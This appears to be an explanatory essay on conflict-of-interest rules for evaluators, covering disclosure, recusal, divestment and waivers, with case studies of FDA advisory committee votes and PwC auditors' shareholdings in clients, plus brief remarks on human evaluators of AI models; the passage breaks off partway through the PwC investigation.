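# Conflict-of-interest rules for evaluators: disclosure, recusal and divestment in medicine, finance and AI

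## What a conflict of interest is and what can be done about one

A conflict of interest exists when a secondary interest, such as money, risks distorting a judgment that other people trust someone to make impartially. An accountant who audits a company in which she has invested her savings has one. So does a professor who advises a drug regulator while taking fees from the drug's manufacturer, or an engineer who tests an AI system while owning shares in the company that built it. These people are evaluators, who judge a product, company or system for the benefit of others. Most of those others cannot check the work themselves, since patients cannot rerun a drug trial and small investors cannot go through a company's ledgers.

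Evaluators and their institutions have three main remedies for a conflict of interest. The evaluator can tell someone about the interest and keep it (disclosure), take no part in matters related to it (recusal), or sell it or give it up (divestment). Medicine and finance have long experience with all three. Evaluation of frontier AI models (the most capable ones, from developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) is much newer, and its practices are less settled.

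### The definition

The usual definition of a conflict of interest goes back to the Harvard political philosopher Dennis Thompson. His *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993) describes conditions in which a secondary interest tends to unduly influence professional judgment about a primary one. The US Institute of Medicine's *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* (2009) builds on his account. Its chapter on definitions, *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, refers to "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" of such influence.

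The primary interest is what the job exists to serve, such as the welfare of patients or the integrity of research. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends. Most are respectable, and they become a problem only when they outweigh the primary interest in a decision. Rules concentrate on financial interests, meaning anything whose value to the evaluator can change with the finding, such as shares, fees, grants or a promised job. Money is easier to count than ambition, and so easier to regulate fairly, but the committee did not think it more corrupting.

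A conflict between two duties is not a conflict of interest. For example, a doctor may have to choose between keeping a patient's confidentiality and protecting someone the patient might infect. Both are primary interests, so divestment would not resolve the conflict.

Because the committee defines a conflict in terms of risk, a conflict exists on its account whether or not the secondary interest has influenced anybody. Someone who has bent a judgment for money has committed a separate offence, such as scientific misconduct or taking kickbacks, which calls for different procedures. Pointing out a conflict is therefore not an accusation, and universities now write this into their rules, as in MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* (2025).

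People with conflicts often still take offence. Some reply that they would never let money sway them. The committee answered that outsiders usually cannot establish motives, and that any serious attempt would be slow and intrusive. Others ask critics to judge the work and ignore the money. But many people who depend on a judgment cannot assess it, and the few who can may do so only after the harm is done. Many decisions are also close, with decent reasons on either side. This last point seems especially important for evaluators, whose findings rest on many small choices that readers don't see.

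Some conflicts are also more serious than others. To judge how likely undue influence is, the committee looked at the value of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and how much discretion the person has. The lead investigator of a clinical trial has much more discretion than a laboratory technician, because the investigator decides which patients are eligible and which side effects to attribute to the treatment. An AI tester who picks the tests and sets the threshold for a "dangerous" result has discretion closer to the lead investigator's. The possible harm also matters, and it depends on how much is at stake, how many people the decision affects, and whether anyone independent reviews it.

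### Appearances, and the employer's stake

Many policies separate actual conflicts from apparent ones, though they disagree about how to distinguish them. Under *Declaration of interests*, the guidance that UKRI, Britain's public research funder, gives its assessors, staff classify each declared interest as an actual conflict, a perceived conflict or no conflict. The National Academies committee objected that this kind of sorting implies a conflict is "actual" only once someone's judgment has gone wrong, and that it invites accusations based only on the suspicions of uninformed people.

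American officials have a clearer rule. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009), which interprets a criminal statute on officials' conflicts, disqualifies an official from a matter that would have a "direct and predictable effect" on an interest the official holds. This test can be applied without knowing what the official is thinking. If there is no such effect but a reasonable person might still doubt the official's impartiality, there is an appearance of conflict. In one of the regulation's examples, an engineer at the Environmental Protection Agency used to work for a waste company and will receive a pension of $500 a month from it. His inspections of the company will not change his pension, so he has no disqualifying interest, but he should still consider whether a reasonable person would question his impartiality.

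A person can also have a conflict without owning anything. The same rules treat the interests of an official's spouse, minor child, general partner and employer as the official's own, along with those of any organisation with which the official is negotiating for a job. For example, a university researcher might sit on a committee reviewing a company's new heart device while her university helps the same company develop a dialysis machine. She may take part in that review because the verdict will not affect the university's contract. But if the committee turns to the dialysis machine, and its comments will oblige the university to do more testing, she shares the university's stake in the outcome.

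An organisation can have a conflict of interest even if no individual in it does. The Institute of Medicine's *Institutional Conflicts of Interest* (2009) reports that the American Academy of Family Physicians expected about 42% of its 2006–07 income, $34 million out of $80 million, to come from the drug industry. Without industry money, it would have had to raise members' dues by about $600, to roughly $1,000 a year.

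Institutional conflicts are harder to police than personal ones. If a professor declares her shares, a superior with nothing to gain can decide what to do, but when the institution itself depends on the money, the people who would review the arrangement often depend on it for their own success. The committee therefore wanted the institution's governing body to take charge. An institution can sell its shares in a company, turn down the work or ask another institution to review it, but it cannot recuse itself while its own staff continue the work.

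### What each remedy does to a $10,000 stake

Suppose an evaluator owns $200,000 of shares in an AI developer and is about to report on its new model. If the model deserves a bad report, and a bad report would cut the share price by 5%, reporting honestly would cost the evaluator $10,000. With a holding of $15,000, it would cost $750.

Disclosure tells others about the evaluator's $10,000 stake but doesn't reduce it. If she tells her institution, it can act, provided she gives enough detail. The National Academies committee warned about declarations of payments "over $20,000" when the true figure is $200,000. With a form that vague, the institution in the example couldn't tell a $1,000 stake from a $10,000 one.

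Public disclosure leaves readers to decide how far to discount the report. It may also deter people from acquiring interests they would be embarrassed to declare. But the National Academies' *Policies on Conflict of Interest* stresses that disclosure alone does not resolve a conflict, and some experiments suggest that it can backfire.

Recusal leaves the evaluator's financial interest in place but takes away her say in the result. She still loses $10,000 if a colleague writes an unfavourable report. How well recusal works depends on what counts as "taking no part". UKRI does not let panellists with a conflict see the reviewers' comments on the application concerned, and may ask them to leave the room during the discussion. Recused US federal officials may not directly supervise the subordinate who does the work in their place. Even so, the colleague may know that her savings depend on the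 result. The evaluation also loses her expertise, which matters little in a large agency but a lot in a team of four.

Divestment brings the $10,000 down to zero but leaves other ties, such as friendships at the developer or the hope of a job there. Timing also matters, because an evaluator who sells after seeing the test results only passes her loss to the buyer. If she sells beforehand but plans to buy back after the report, her incentive reverses, since a bad report would save her $10,000 on the same number of shares.

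Selling can also be costly or impractical. US officials whose agencies direct them to sell may be able to defer the tax on their gains, but an interest in a trust or partnership can be hard to sell, and a conflict arising from a spouse's job is even harder to remove. US federal law has no general requirement to divest, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Entering the Executive Branch of Government*. Certain regulatory officials face specific requirements, and agency ethics officers can require others to divest.

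Institutions tend to choose milder remedies over eliminating the conflict. The National Academies committee put elimination early in its model procedure but acknowledged that, in its experience, people often treat it as a last option. It cited an analysis by Boyd and colleagues (2004) of financial ties that researchers had disclosed at the University of California. When the university decided that a conflict needed managing, it most often required disclosure in publications and talks (40% of cases), and in 22% it had the researcher end the relationship for the length of the project.

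### Waivers, thresholds and waiting periods

Sometimes the only person who can do the job properly has a conflict of interest. A waiver is official permission for that person to take part anyway. The evaluator keeps the $10,000 stake and still writes the report, but someone in authority has reviewed and accepted the stake. US agencies will generally consider a waiver only if neither recusal nor divestment is reasonable, according to the Office of Government Ethics' *Resolving Conflicts of Interest*.

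Medical schools have a similar escape clause for "compelling circumstances", such as when the surgeon who can safely fit a complex new implant also has a financial interest in it. Such a clause can be loose. In a 2003 survey that the National Academies committee reviewed, 81% of the medical schools that responded let researchers with a significant financial interest run studies on human participants in compelling circumstances. Only 26% had defined what those were.

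A de minimis threshold is a value below which a holding counts as too small to matter. For US officials dealing with a matter that involves specific parties, such as a contract or an investigation, the limit is $15,000 in publicly traded shares. The Office of Government Ethics' *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002) raised it from $5,000. The limit covers the household, so a married couple with $8,000 each in the same bidder exceeds it. It applies to the shares' current value, so an official whose shares rise from below $15,000 to $17,500 must step aside, obtain a waiver or sell the excess. The limit is $25,000 for shares in a company that is affected by the matter but isn't a party to it, such as a competitor.

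The evaluator in the example could meet the $15,000 limit by selling $185,000 of her shares. An honest bad report would then cost her $750. But the size of her holding is only a rough guide to how much she could lose. If a bad report would wipe out 60% of a fragile company's value, a permitted $15,000 holding puts $9,000 at risk, almost as much as the $10,000 she stood to lose on her original $200,000. The exemption covers only publicly traded shares, which excludes many start-ups, where swings of that size are most likely. UKRI is stricter about shares and has no exemption for small stakes in a company named in an application, though it allows assessors to receive up to £5,000 a year in personal payments from the applicant's organisation.

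Cooling-off periods require a gap between working for a company and evaluating it, in either order. UKRI has a similar rule, which treats having been an applicant's line manager or doctoral supervisor in the last three years as a conflict. Waiting may weaken old loyalties, but it doesn't remove a financial interest. A former employee who kept $200,000 of stock still faces the same $10,000 loss three years later.

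A waiting period in the other direction, before an evaluator may join the developer, guards against a conflict that selling shares cannot remove. Suppose the evaluator hopes for a job at the developer worth an extra $50,000, and a bad report would lower her chance of getting it by 20 percentage points. An honest bad report would again cost her an expected $10,000, but she has no investment to disclose or sell.

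### Less bias and more credibility

The National Academies committee said that conflict-of-interest rules are meant to protect the integrity of professional judgment and to sustain public confidence in it. A rule can achieve one of these purposes without the other, though the two are easy to confuse.

If the evaluator sells her $200,000 of shares without telling anyone, there is less pressure on her judgment, but outsiders have no more reason to believe her than before. If a different evaluator, whom money would never have swayed, is made to sell and people can verify the sale, his report is no better, but readers gain a reason to rely on it because they had no way of knowing that money wouldn't sway him.

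The effect of public disclosure is odder, because it depends on the finding. A reader who learns of the $200,000 should trust a favourable report less, since the evaluator had $10,000 at stake, and a damning report more, since writing it cost her money.

Credibility here means good reason to believe, which is different from a feeling of trust. The National Academies committee wanted trust to rest on "reasonable expectations". A rule that reassured the public without changing evaluators' incentives would make matters worse, because people would rely more on judgments that were no better. To learn whether a rule reduces bias, researchers have to compare findings made with and without the stake. Studying credibility requires looking at what outsiders can verify and how they use it. In 2009 the committee knew of no evaluation of the effects of different ways of managing conflicts, and called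 this a significant deficit.

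## Expert committees at the US Food and Drug Administration

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States, and it asks committees of outside experts for advice on many of the harder decisions. Doctors, statisticians and other specialists meet in public, question the drug's manufacturer (the sponsor) and the agency's own scientists, and then vote on questions such as whether the FDA should approve the drug. The vote does not bind the agency, but the FDA fully follows its committees 84% of the time and partly follows them another 10%, according to *Innovation Adoption by Committee* (Canen and Iaryczower, 2024).

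An expert who knows enough about a disease to judge a new drug for it may well have worked for a company that sells drugs for it. Companies pay such experts to run trials, give talks and sit on advisory boards, and some of the experts buy shares. The FDA therefore has to decide, meeting by meeting, who can take part. Its committees are also unusually useful for studying whether financial ties affect an evaluator's findings. Members vote on the same drug after hearing the same evidence, and the transcripts are public, so researchers can compare the votes of members with and without a financial stake.

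### From the form to the meeting

Before a meeting, each member discloses on a confidential form any investments, jobs, consulting work, contracts and grants linked to the meeting's topic, including those of a spouse or dependent child. FDA staff then review the form and decide whether the member has a financial conflict or an appearance problem, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Staff rely on what members declare. Officials told GAO that they don't check other sources because they consider them unreliable or not directly relevant, although a federal register has listed drug and device companies' payments to doctors since 2014.

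If the staff find a problem, they can keep the member out of the meeting or seek permission for her to take part. The kind of permission depends on the problem. Members can also choose to step aside.

Committee members are temporary federal employees, so the criminal statute on officials' conflicts, 18 U.S.C. 208, applies to them. The statute allows two waivers:

- Under section 208(b)(1), the agency must find that the interest is "not so substantial" that it would be likely to affect the integrity of the member's services.
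- Under section 208(b)(3), which covers advisory committees specifically, the agency must find that the need for the member's services outweighs the potential for a conflict.

The first test concerns the size of the stake, while the second can excuse a large stake if the expert is hard enough to replace. In applying them, the FDA has considered the type of interest, who holds it and how much it is worth, according to *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* (2006).

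A regulation, 5 CFR 2635.502, covers the appearance of a conflict of interest. It lets the agency authorise a member to take part if the government's interest in her participation outweighs the concern that a reasonable person may question the integrity of the agency's work.

Committee members can hold some interests without a waiver. The exemptions in 5 CFR 2640 for small holdings of publicly traded shares cover them as well as other officials, so a member with $12,000 of the sponsor's shares can vote on its drug. Diversified funds are exempt whatever their value, even if the fund owns some of the sponsor's shares. A fund that concentrates on one sector, such as health care, is exempt only up to $50,000. Few practising doctors could serve without another exemption, which covers money that committee members earn from prescribing medical products or from working at a hospital that uses them.

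The FDA must publish each waiver at least 15 days before the meeting, along with the reasons for granting it and the type and size of the interest. Staff also announce the waiver when the meeting opens. The agency does not publish appearance authorisations because, according to its officials, federal ethics regulations generally prohibit doing so.

### Seventeen meetings on opioids

GAO looked at the 17 most recent meetings of the two committees that review opioids, held from June 2018 to May 2025. The FDA sent members 496 invitations to these meetings, or about 29 per meeting. In 15 cases (3%), members did not take part because of a conflict. The FDA granted eight exceptions, one waiver and seven appearance authorisations, and the public could read about only the waiver.

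The FDA's 17 other drug committees had somewhat more recusals. From June 2018 to the end of fiscal year 2024, they sent 2,566 invitations, with 123 recusals (5%) and 51 waivers. The cancer drugs committee had 57 of the recusals and 24 of the waivers, probably because so many cancer specialists work on company trials. These counts leave out anyone the FDA passed over before sending an invitation, so a low number of recusals could mean that staff are lenient or that they had already chosen people with few ties.

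The one waiver in the opioid group was for a January 2025 meeting on an injection for leg pain caused by a herniated disc. A member owned shares worth between $25,000 and $50,000 in two companies that competed with the sponsor, more than the $25,000 exemption for shares in competitors allows. The FDA found that it needed the member's expertise and that the holding was not substantial enough to matter. It noted that the shares made up less than 5% of the member's investments outside real estate. If the committee's advice had moved both share prices by 5%, the member would have gained or lost at most $2,500.

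Shares in a competitor create the opposite incentive to shares in the sponsor, since rivals usually benefit when a new drug fails. In *D & A Pharma v Commission and EMA* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union annulled a drug refusal over an expert's tie to a rival product. The European Commission had refused to let the French company D&A Pharma sell Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence, after the European Medicines Agency's drug committee advised against it. The committee had consulted a group of experts that included a principal investigator for a rival treatment. The company only had to show a legitimate doubt about impartiality that nothing in the procedure had dispelled, not that the expert was biased or had swayed the others. Under the American rules, the FDA could have considered a waiver for such an expert.

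The public can check an individual FDA waiver but can't check whether the agency treats similar cases alike, because the FDA no longer publishes its method for deciding which committee members to admit and which to exclude. In 2019 it withdrew the published method, a ten-step procedure from 2008, intending to update it for a 2012 change in the law. By March 2026 it had not published a replacement. The 2012 law requires guidance on how the FDA reviews interests that members disclose but that do not disqualify them under section 208. Officials told GAO in July 2025 that they had a draft under review. GAO recommended that the FDA set a date for the new guidance and in the meantime post whatever method it is using, and the FDA's parent department agreed.

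### The painkiller vote and the cap on waivers

The argument over these waivers became heated because of Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck withdrew in 2004 over its cardiovascular risks. According to the Searle Civil Justice Institute's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2013), an FDA committee had recommended approving the drug in 1999, and four of the six members had waivers.

In February 2005 the FDA asked a panel whether Vioxx and two related drugs, Celebrex and Bextra, should be on the market. Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, report that panellists who had taken consulting fees from one or more of the manufacturers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for panellists without conflicts. If the FDA had excluded the members with conflicts, the panel would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

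The gap is striking, but it comes from a single meeting. *The New York Times* counted ten voters with industry ties, so the 93% is based on about 30 votes. The consultants may also have favored these drugs before anyone paid them.

A 2005 bill in Congress would have banned committee members with conflicts of interest altogether. In 2006 the Canadian medical journal CMAJ reported that the bill's supporters had attached a rider on the subject to the FDA's budget for the second time. The ban failed, but in 2007 Congress limited the share of meeting places that the FDA could fill by waiver. GAO describes a cap that fell by five percentage points a year, from 95% in fiscal year 2008 to 75% in 2012. The statute set these percentages relative to the 2007 waiver rate, so by 2012 the FDA could grant waivers at no more than three-quarters of that rate.

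Congress removed the cap in 2012. Medical Xpress (2013) reported on a paper whose lead author, a former FDA official named Wood, opposed the change, warning that panels with too many industry-linked experts might be more likely to dismiss evidence of risks. The paper described removing the cap as a top priority of the drug industry, but others also wanted looser rules. The head of the FDA's drug centre had said that restrictions made it difficult to fill vacancies with experts in highly technical areas of drug science, and a coalition of 80 patient groups had lobbied for a less strict approach, according to the Searle report.

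The FDA did not go back to granting large numbers of waivers after the cap ended. GAO found that between zero and almost 4% of meeting participants received waivers each year in fiscal years 2015 to 2024. The FDA could have granted more but chose not to, so its own practice seems to have mattered more than the legal cap.

### Votes with and without a financial tie

Lurie worked at Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA for fuller disclosure. He and his colleagues reviewed the records of all 221 drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. Members and voting consultants declared a conflict in 28% of their appearances, and at least one person did so at 73% of meetings. Recusals were rare, at about 1%.

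To study votes, the team picked one yes-or-no question from each of 76 meetings about a specific drug. They excluded meetings where the vote was unanimous or nobody had a tie, since these can't show whether people with ties vote differently. That left 23 meetings. Members with any tie, whether to the sponsor or to a competitor, were 1.10 times as likely to vote for the drug as members without one (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.17). The figure was 1.20 (1.12 to 1.28) for ties to a competitor and 0.74 (0.39 to 1.39) for ties to the sponsor. Only 11 meetings were usable for the sponsor estimate, and its interval is too wide to tell us much.

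This pattern is strange because someone with a stake in a competitor would seem to have a reason to vote no. Lurie and colleagues offered several explanations. The sponsor figure might be due to chance, given the small numbers, or the FDA might have screened out the members with the largest sponsor ties. A third possibility is that people who work with drug companies of any kind tend to view new drugs more favorably. If that is right, making a member sell her shares or end a contract would do little to change her vote.

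The team also recounted each vote without the members who had conflicts. The result became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at 8, but the majority never changed sides. The FDA then commissioned the consultancy ERG to extend the work to three of the agency's centres and the period covered to early 2008. That study, finished in 2009, found no statistically significant relationship between members' conflicts and their votes.

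In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, Pham-Kanter (2014) got a clearer answer from a much larger dataset of 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Her main innovation was to separate members with ties only to the sponsor from members who also had ties to its competitors. She reported odds ratios, which are the odds of a vote for the sponsor in each group divided by the odds among members with no ties.

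Odds ratios are easy to misread as ratios of probabilities. Suppose members with no ties vote for the sponsor 60% of the time, or odds of 1.5 to 1. The odds ratio for members with ties only to the sponsor is 1.49, so their odds would be about 2.24 to 1, or a 69% chance.

| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio | p-value | Chance of voting for the sponsor, from an assumed 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | – | 60% |
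| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 | 64% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 0.03 | 69% |
| Advisory board seat, sponsor only | 4.97 | 0.005 | 88% |

The assumed 60% is realistic, since experts without conflicts in the Searle data voted for approval 62.6% of the time. At a conference panel covered by AJMC, Pham-Kanter put the difference for members with a tie to the sponsor at about 10 percentage points.

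The advisory board figure is the largest but is imprecise. Working back from its p-value gives a rough 95% range for the odds ratio of 1.6 to 15, or a 71% to 96% chance on the same assumption. It seems safe to conclude that these members were friendlier to the sponsor, though the size of the difference is uncertain.

Members with ties to both sides did not vote significantly differently from members with no ties, but I would be cautious about concluding that opposing ties cancel out.

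 The two estimates, 1.49 and 1.16, are close enough that chance could easily explain the gap between them.

Other ties only to the sponsor were also associated with more votes in its favor. The Milbank Quarterly's announcement of the study, *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014), lists owning part of the company and giving paid talks for it among these ties.

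Raising one member's chance of voting yes from 60% to 69% rarely changes a committee's advice. If 11 members vote independently, each with a 60% chance of voting yes, one member's vote decides the outcome only when the other ten split five to five, which happens about 20% of the time. If that member had a tie to the sponsor, the chance of a favourable majority would therefore rise by about 2 percentage points, or by 5 to 6 points if the tie were a seat on the sponsor's advisory board. Real members don't vote independently, because they hear the same evidence and often agree. The true effect is therefore probably smaller in lopsided cases and larger in close ones. Several members with the same tie would also matter more than one, as the painkiller vote suggests.

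None of these studies can establish that financial ties caused the votes, because the ties were not assigned at random. A company setting up an advisory board has good reason to invite doctors who already favor its drug. The studies also cover only the ties that the FDA allowed committee members to have, so they provide little evidence about the ties it excluded.

The Searle Civil Justice Institute examined 5,719 votes from 1997 to 2012 and found that experts with conflicts voted for approval about as often as experts without them (64.2% against 62.6%, p = 0.22). The institute's board of overseers included lawyers from the drug companies Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline, but the institute said its work went through independent peer review.

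Its result may still be compatible with Pham-Kanter's. In the institute's data for 2002 to 2012, 89.1% of conflicts involved a competitor, so only about 11% involved the sponsor alone. If sponsor-only ties are the ones that matter, pooling them with the others would hide most of the effect.

Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand (2026), in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, reviewed 18 studies and called the evidence on members' votes mixed. They searched medical databases, so they may have missed work in economics journals, including the most important study of what happens when experts with conflicts of interest leave the committees.

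### The cost in expertise

That study, *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (2019), is by James Cooper and Joseph Golec, who also wrote the Searle reports. They found that the effect of financial ties depended on how they defined a tie. With the FDA's narrow definition, members with conflicts were slightly more likely to vote for approval, but with a broader definition they were significantly less likely to. Members' own characteristics, such as expertise, explained their votes better than financial ties did.

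They then looked at what happened after Congress passed a law that, in their view, effectively excluded members with conflicts. Members' average expertise fell sharply, and votes for approval went up. The law's supporters would have expected the opposite, because if financial ties had been pushing committees towards approval, removing the members who had them should have reduced the votes in favour.

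This is the best evidence that recusal can backfire. A specialist may notice a weakness in a trial that a generalist would miss, so a committee that has lost its specialists may be easier for a sponsor to persuade. An earlier version of the paper, *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, reported a weaker link between ties and votes but the same fall in expertise and rise in approval votes, so those two findings did not depend on the change in definitions.

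There are still two reasons for caution. A comparison of committees before and after a law is reliable only to the extent that it accounts for everything else that changed, including the drugs that companies submitted. Also, a vote for approval is not necessarily a mistake. The newer committees might have voted to approve more drugs because they were easier to persuade, or because the drugs were better.

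In *FDA Advisory Committees*, Golec and Cooper (2015) compared members' votes with the agency's later decisions, which comes closer to measuring the quality of the votes. Members with conflicts were around 40% less likely than other members to disagree with an FDA decision to approve a drug. But the agency usually follows its committees, so a member who votes with the majority will tend to agree with the FDA whether or not the majority is right. Agreement would also be a poor sign of accuracy if the FDA itself were too friendly to industry.

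In *Experts and Financial Ties*, Kyle and Camara tried to separate advisers' skill from their bias. Advisers with industry ties published more and won more federal research grants. In their voting model, advisers with ties were both more skilled and more likely to vote for the drug, but removing the ties changed the probability of a favourable vote only slightly. This makes choosing advisers harder for a regulator, because the more skilled advisers also tend to be the more biased ones.

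The agency could also appoint different kinds of experts. Canen and Iaryczower used transcripts and votes from 2007 to 2020 to model how committees learn from presenters' answers, then simulated committees of government scientists or of people from top research institutions. Neither change consistently improved accuracy, but cutting discussion time was generally very harmful. This matters for recusal because a recused member can't ask questions or vote.

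Defenders of strict rules can argue that the FDA hasn't tried hard enough to find experts without ties. Lurie and colleagues pointed out that 7 of the 16 committees they studied had kept their conflict rates at or below 20%. But they did not measure those committees' expertise, and what works in one field may not work in another. The cancer committee's many waivers suggest that experts without ties are scarcest where companies and researchers work most closely together.

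A narrower rule could exclude only people who sit on the sponsor's own advisory board and have no ties to its competitors. This would address the strongest association in the voting studies while removing far fewer experts than a ban on all industry ties.

### People the rules miss

Voting members face the strictest checks, but the FDA also invites guest speakers to present scientific information to its committees. These speakers fill in a similar form. The agency can withdraw an invitation, but it can also let a speaker with a conflict present without a formal waiver. GAO found that 15 of the 22 guest speakers at the 17 opioid meetings made statements about their financial interests, which included consulting fees from drug companies.

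Members of the public can also speak, and the FDA encourages them to declare their interests but does not require it. In 109 of 137 public presentations at the same meetings, the speaker made a statement about interests, and most of those speakers said they had no relevant interest. Several speakers had accepted travel or lodging from the company whose drug was under review. Lurie and colleagues had earlier counted 47 cases from 2001 to 2004 in which a sponsor flew a speaker to a meeting.

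Financial conflicts are much more strongly linked to opinion among public speakers than among voting members. According to Gentilini and colleagues, studies consistently found that public speakers with financial conflicts were more likely to give favourable testimony, with odds ratios from 3.0 to 6.1. Much of this must be due to selection, since a company is unlikely to pay the travel costs of a patient whom its drug has harmed. The effect on the committee is similar whatever the cause, because it hears from a lopsided sample of patients.

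Committees also include patient and consumer representatives, many of whom help run advocacy groups. In *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, Kanter (who published the 2014 voting study as Pham-Kanter) and Mankowitz (2026) examined 234 voting meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of the meetings, at least one representative was active in a group that took money from drug companies that year, and at 11% the group's donors included the sponsor of the drug under review. These figures are probably underestimates, because the researchers assumed that a group had no drug company donors if they could not find a donor list.

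The representatives may receive nothing themselves, and the FDA treats this kind of tie as an appearance problem rather than a financial conflict. It could therefore authorise them to take part without telling the public. In *Association of Appearance of Conflicts of Interest With Voting Behavior*, Xu, Emenanjo and colleagues (2017) used internal agency records for 2008 to 2014 and found such authorisations at 27% of 385 meetings. The FDA may also never learn of some ties, because the relevant part of the disclosure form, titled "Other Involvements", takes up about 2% of the form and does not explicitly mention advocacy groups.

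Some committees have a member who represents the drug industry. This member can join the discussion but can't vote, and is exempt from the conflict-of-interest requirements. In April 2025 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, announced that the agency would remove industry representatives wherever the law allowed, but the law requires one on certain drug committees. An open advocate is arguably less of a problem than a supposedly neutral expert with a hidden stake, because everyone knows whose interests the advocate represents.

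The FDA can also avoid the rules by not calling a committee. According to a study reported by RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug and device regulation, 59% of the new drugs the agency approved in 2011 had first gone before a committee, compared with only 6% in 2021.

In 2025 the agency began holding "expert panels", round-table discussions with specialists it chose, and convened five that year. FDA officials told GAO that these are not advisory committees and that the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the law on openness and independence in such bodies, does not cover them. *The FDA Commissioner Is Missing the Point of Advisory Committees* (Zuckerman, 2025) describes one panel in which 12 experts handpicked by Commissioner Makary recommended removing prominent warnings from hormone therapy for menopause. Several months later, health officials announced that they would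 remove them. Makary had dismissed the traditional committees as "bureaucratic, long, often conflicted, and very expensive". Zuckerman, who runs a non-profit think tank and once investigated the FDA for Congress, objected that his panels lacked diversity of opinion and robust reviews of the evidence.

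## Auditors who owned shares in their clients at PricewaterhouseCoopers

US public companies must have an outside accounting firm audit their annual accounts. An auditor who owns shares in the company has a reason to overlook bad news, so the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, bans such holdings. In the 1990s the large accounting firms enforced the ban mainly by asking their staff once a year whether they complied.

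In 1999 the SEC made PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), one of the largest accounting firms, check what its auditors had declared about their shareholdings in clients. The results matter outside accounting too, because many conflict-of-interest systems, including the FDA's, depend on people declaring their own interests.

### No shareholding is small enough

Rule 2-01 of the SEC's Regulation S-X bans auditors from owning shares in their clients. *Report of the Internal Investigation of Independence Issues at PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (Fardella, Hollander-Blumoff and colleagues, 2000) describes how the ban worked in the 1990s. It covered every partner in the firm, so a tax partner in Seattle could not own even one share in a company audited by colleagues in Miami. Below partner level, it covered anyone who did professional work for the client, and managers in any office that did a significant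 part of the audit. Shares held by a spouse, cohabitant or dependant counted as the accountant's own. A parent's or adult child's investment counted only if it was a large part of that person's wealth and the accountant knew about it.

The rule forbade direct interests in a client, such as shares, bonds and options, in any amount. It forbade indirect interests only if they were material, which generally meant more than 5% of the accountant's net worth. Suppose a partner worth $1 million had $100,000 in a mutual fund that invested 2% of its money in a client. Her indirect interest would be $2,000, far below the $50,000 limit. But if PwC also audited the fund, her $100,000 would be a direct interest and she would have to sell.

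The SEC rewrote the rule in November 2000. The new version covers far fewer people but keeps the ban on direct holdings.

| | Rule in the 1990s | Rule since 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Partners covered | All partners in the firm | Those who work on the audit or supervise it, those in the lead audit partner's office, and those who give the client ten or more hours of other services |
| Managers covered | Those serving the client, and those in offices doing a significant part of the audit | Those who work on the audit or supervise it, and those who give the client ten or more hours of other services |
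| Other professional staff covered | Anyone serving the client | Those who work on the audit |
| Direct holdings | None allowed | None allowed |
| Indirect holdings | Allowed unless material | Allowed unless material, with an exemption for stakes of up to 5% in a diversified fund |

The current rule still counts the holdings of spouses and dependants. Further amendments in the SEC's *Qualifications of Accountants*, which took effect in June 2021, were meant to focus the rule on relationships more likely to threaten an auditor's objectivity, but they kept the ban on direct holdings.

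A limit of zero looks extreme compared with the $15,000 that American officials may hold. In one case at PwC, the partner in charge of an audit learned that his wife had a $250 interest in the client through a neighbourhood investment club. A 5% fall in the share price would have lost her $12.50, and it is hard to believe that anyone would distort an audit to avoid losing that amount.

A limit of zero has better arguments behind it than the risk of bias in such cases. The auditing standards that the SEC (1999) quoted in its case against PwC require auditors both to be independent and to avoid situations that may lead outsiders to doubt their independence. Zero is also easy to check, since a firm can match holdings against a list of clients without knowing share prices or anyone's net worth. And an accountant usually loses little by complying, because she can buy shares in some other company,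 whereas a cancer specialist who gives up all work with drug companies may lose much more.

The drawback is that a zero limit turns trivial holdings into violations. This made the numbers at PwC hard to interpret.

### From an anonymous letter to 8,064 violations

In December 1997, two regional managers at the accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand received an anonymous letter alleging that a tax associate in the Tampa office had bought shares in three audit clients he was working for. While the SEC was investigating, Coopers & Lybrand merged with Price Waterhouse in July 1998 to form PwC.

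The SEC found that three people in the Tampa office had owned shares in four clients they served. Five partners or their spouses had held interests in 31 other audit clients, and the firm's retirement plan had owned securities of 45 audit clients. For example, pension staff took until October or November after the merger to give fund managers the list of Price Waterhouse's clients, and in the meantime the plan held shares in 32 of them.

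PwC settled on 14 January 1999 without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC censured the firm and ordered it to look for further violations under the supervision of an outsider the SEC chose. The same day, PwC's leaders wrote to the partners and described the Tampa violations as "aberrant".

The SEC appointed Jess Fardella, a lawyer at the New York firm Lankler Siffert & Wohl. PwC's staff did much of the work, and Fardella's team helped design it and checked samples of the results. In March 1999 the firm emailed a form to about 39,400 people, asking them to report any violation since the last annual declaration, in 1997. On the form, the firm warned them in bold capitals that a false statement to the SEC could lead to criminal charges, and that they might have to hand over their brokerage statements.

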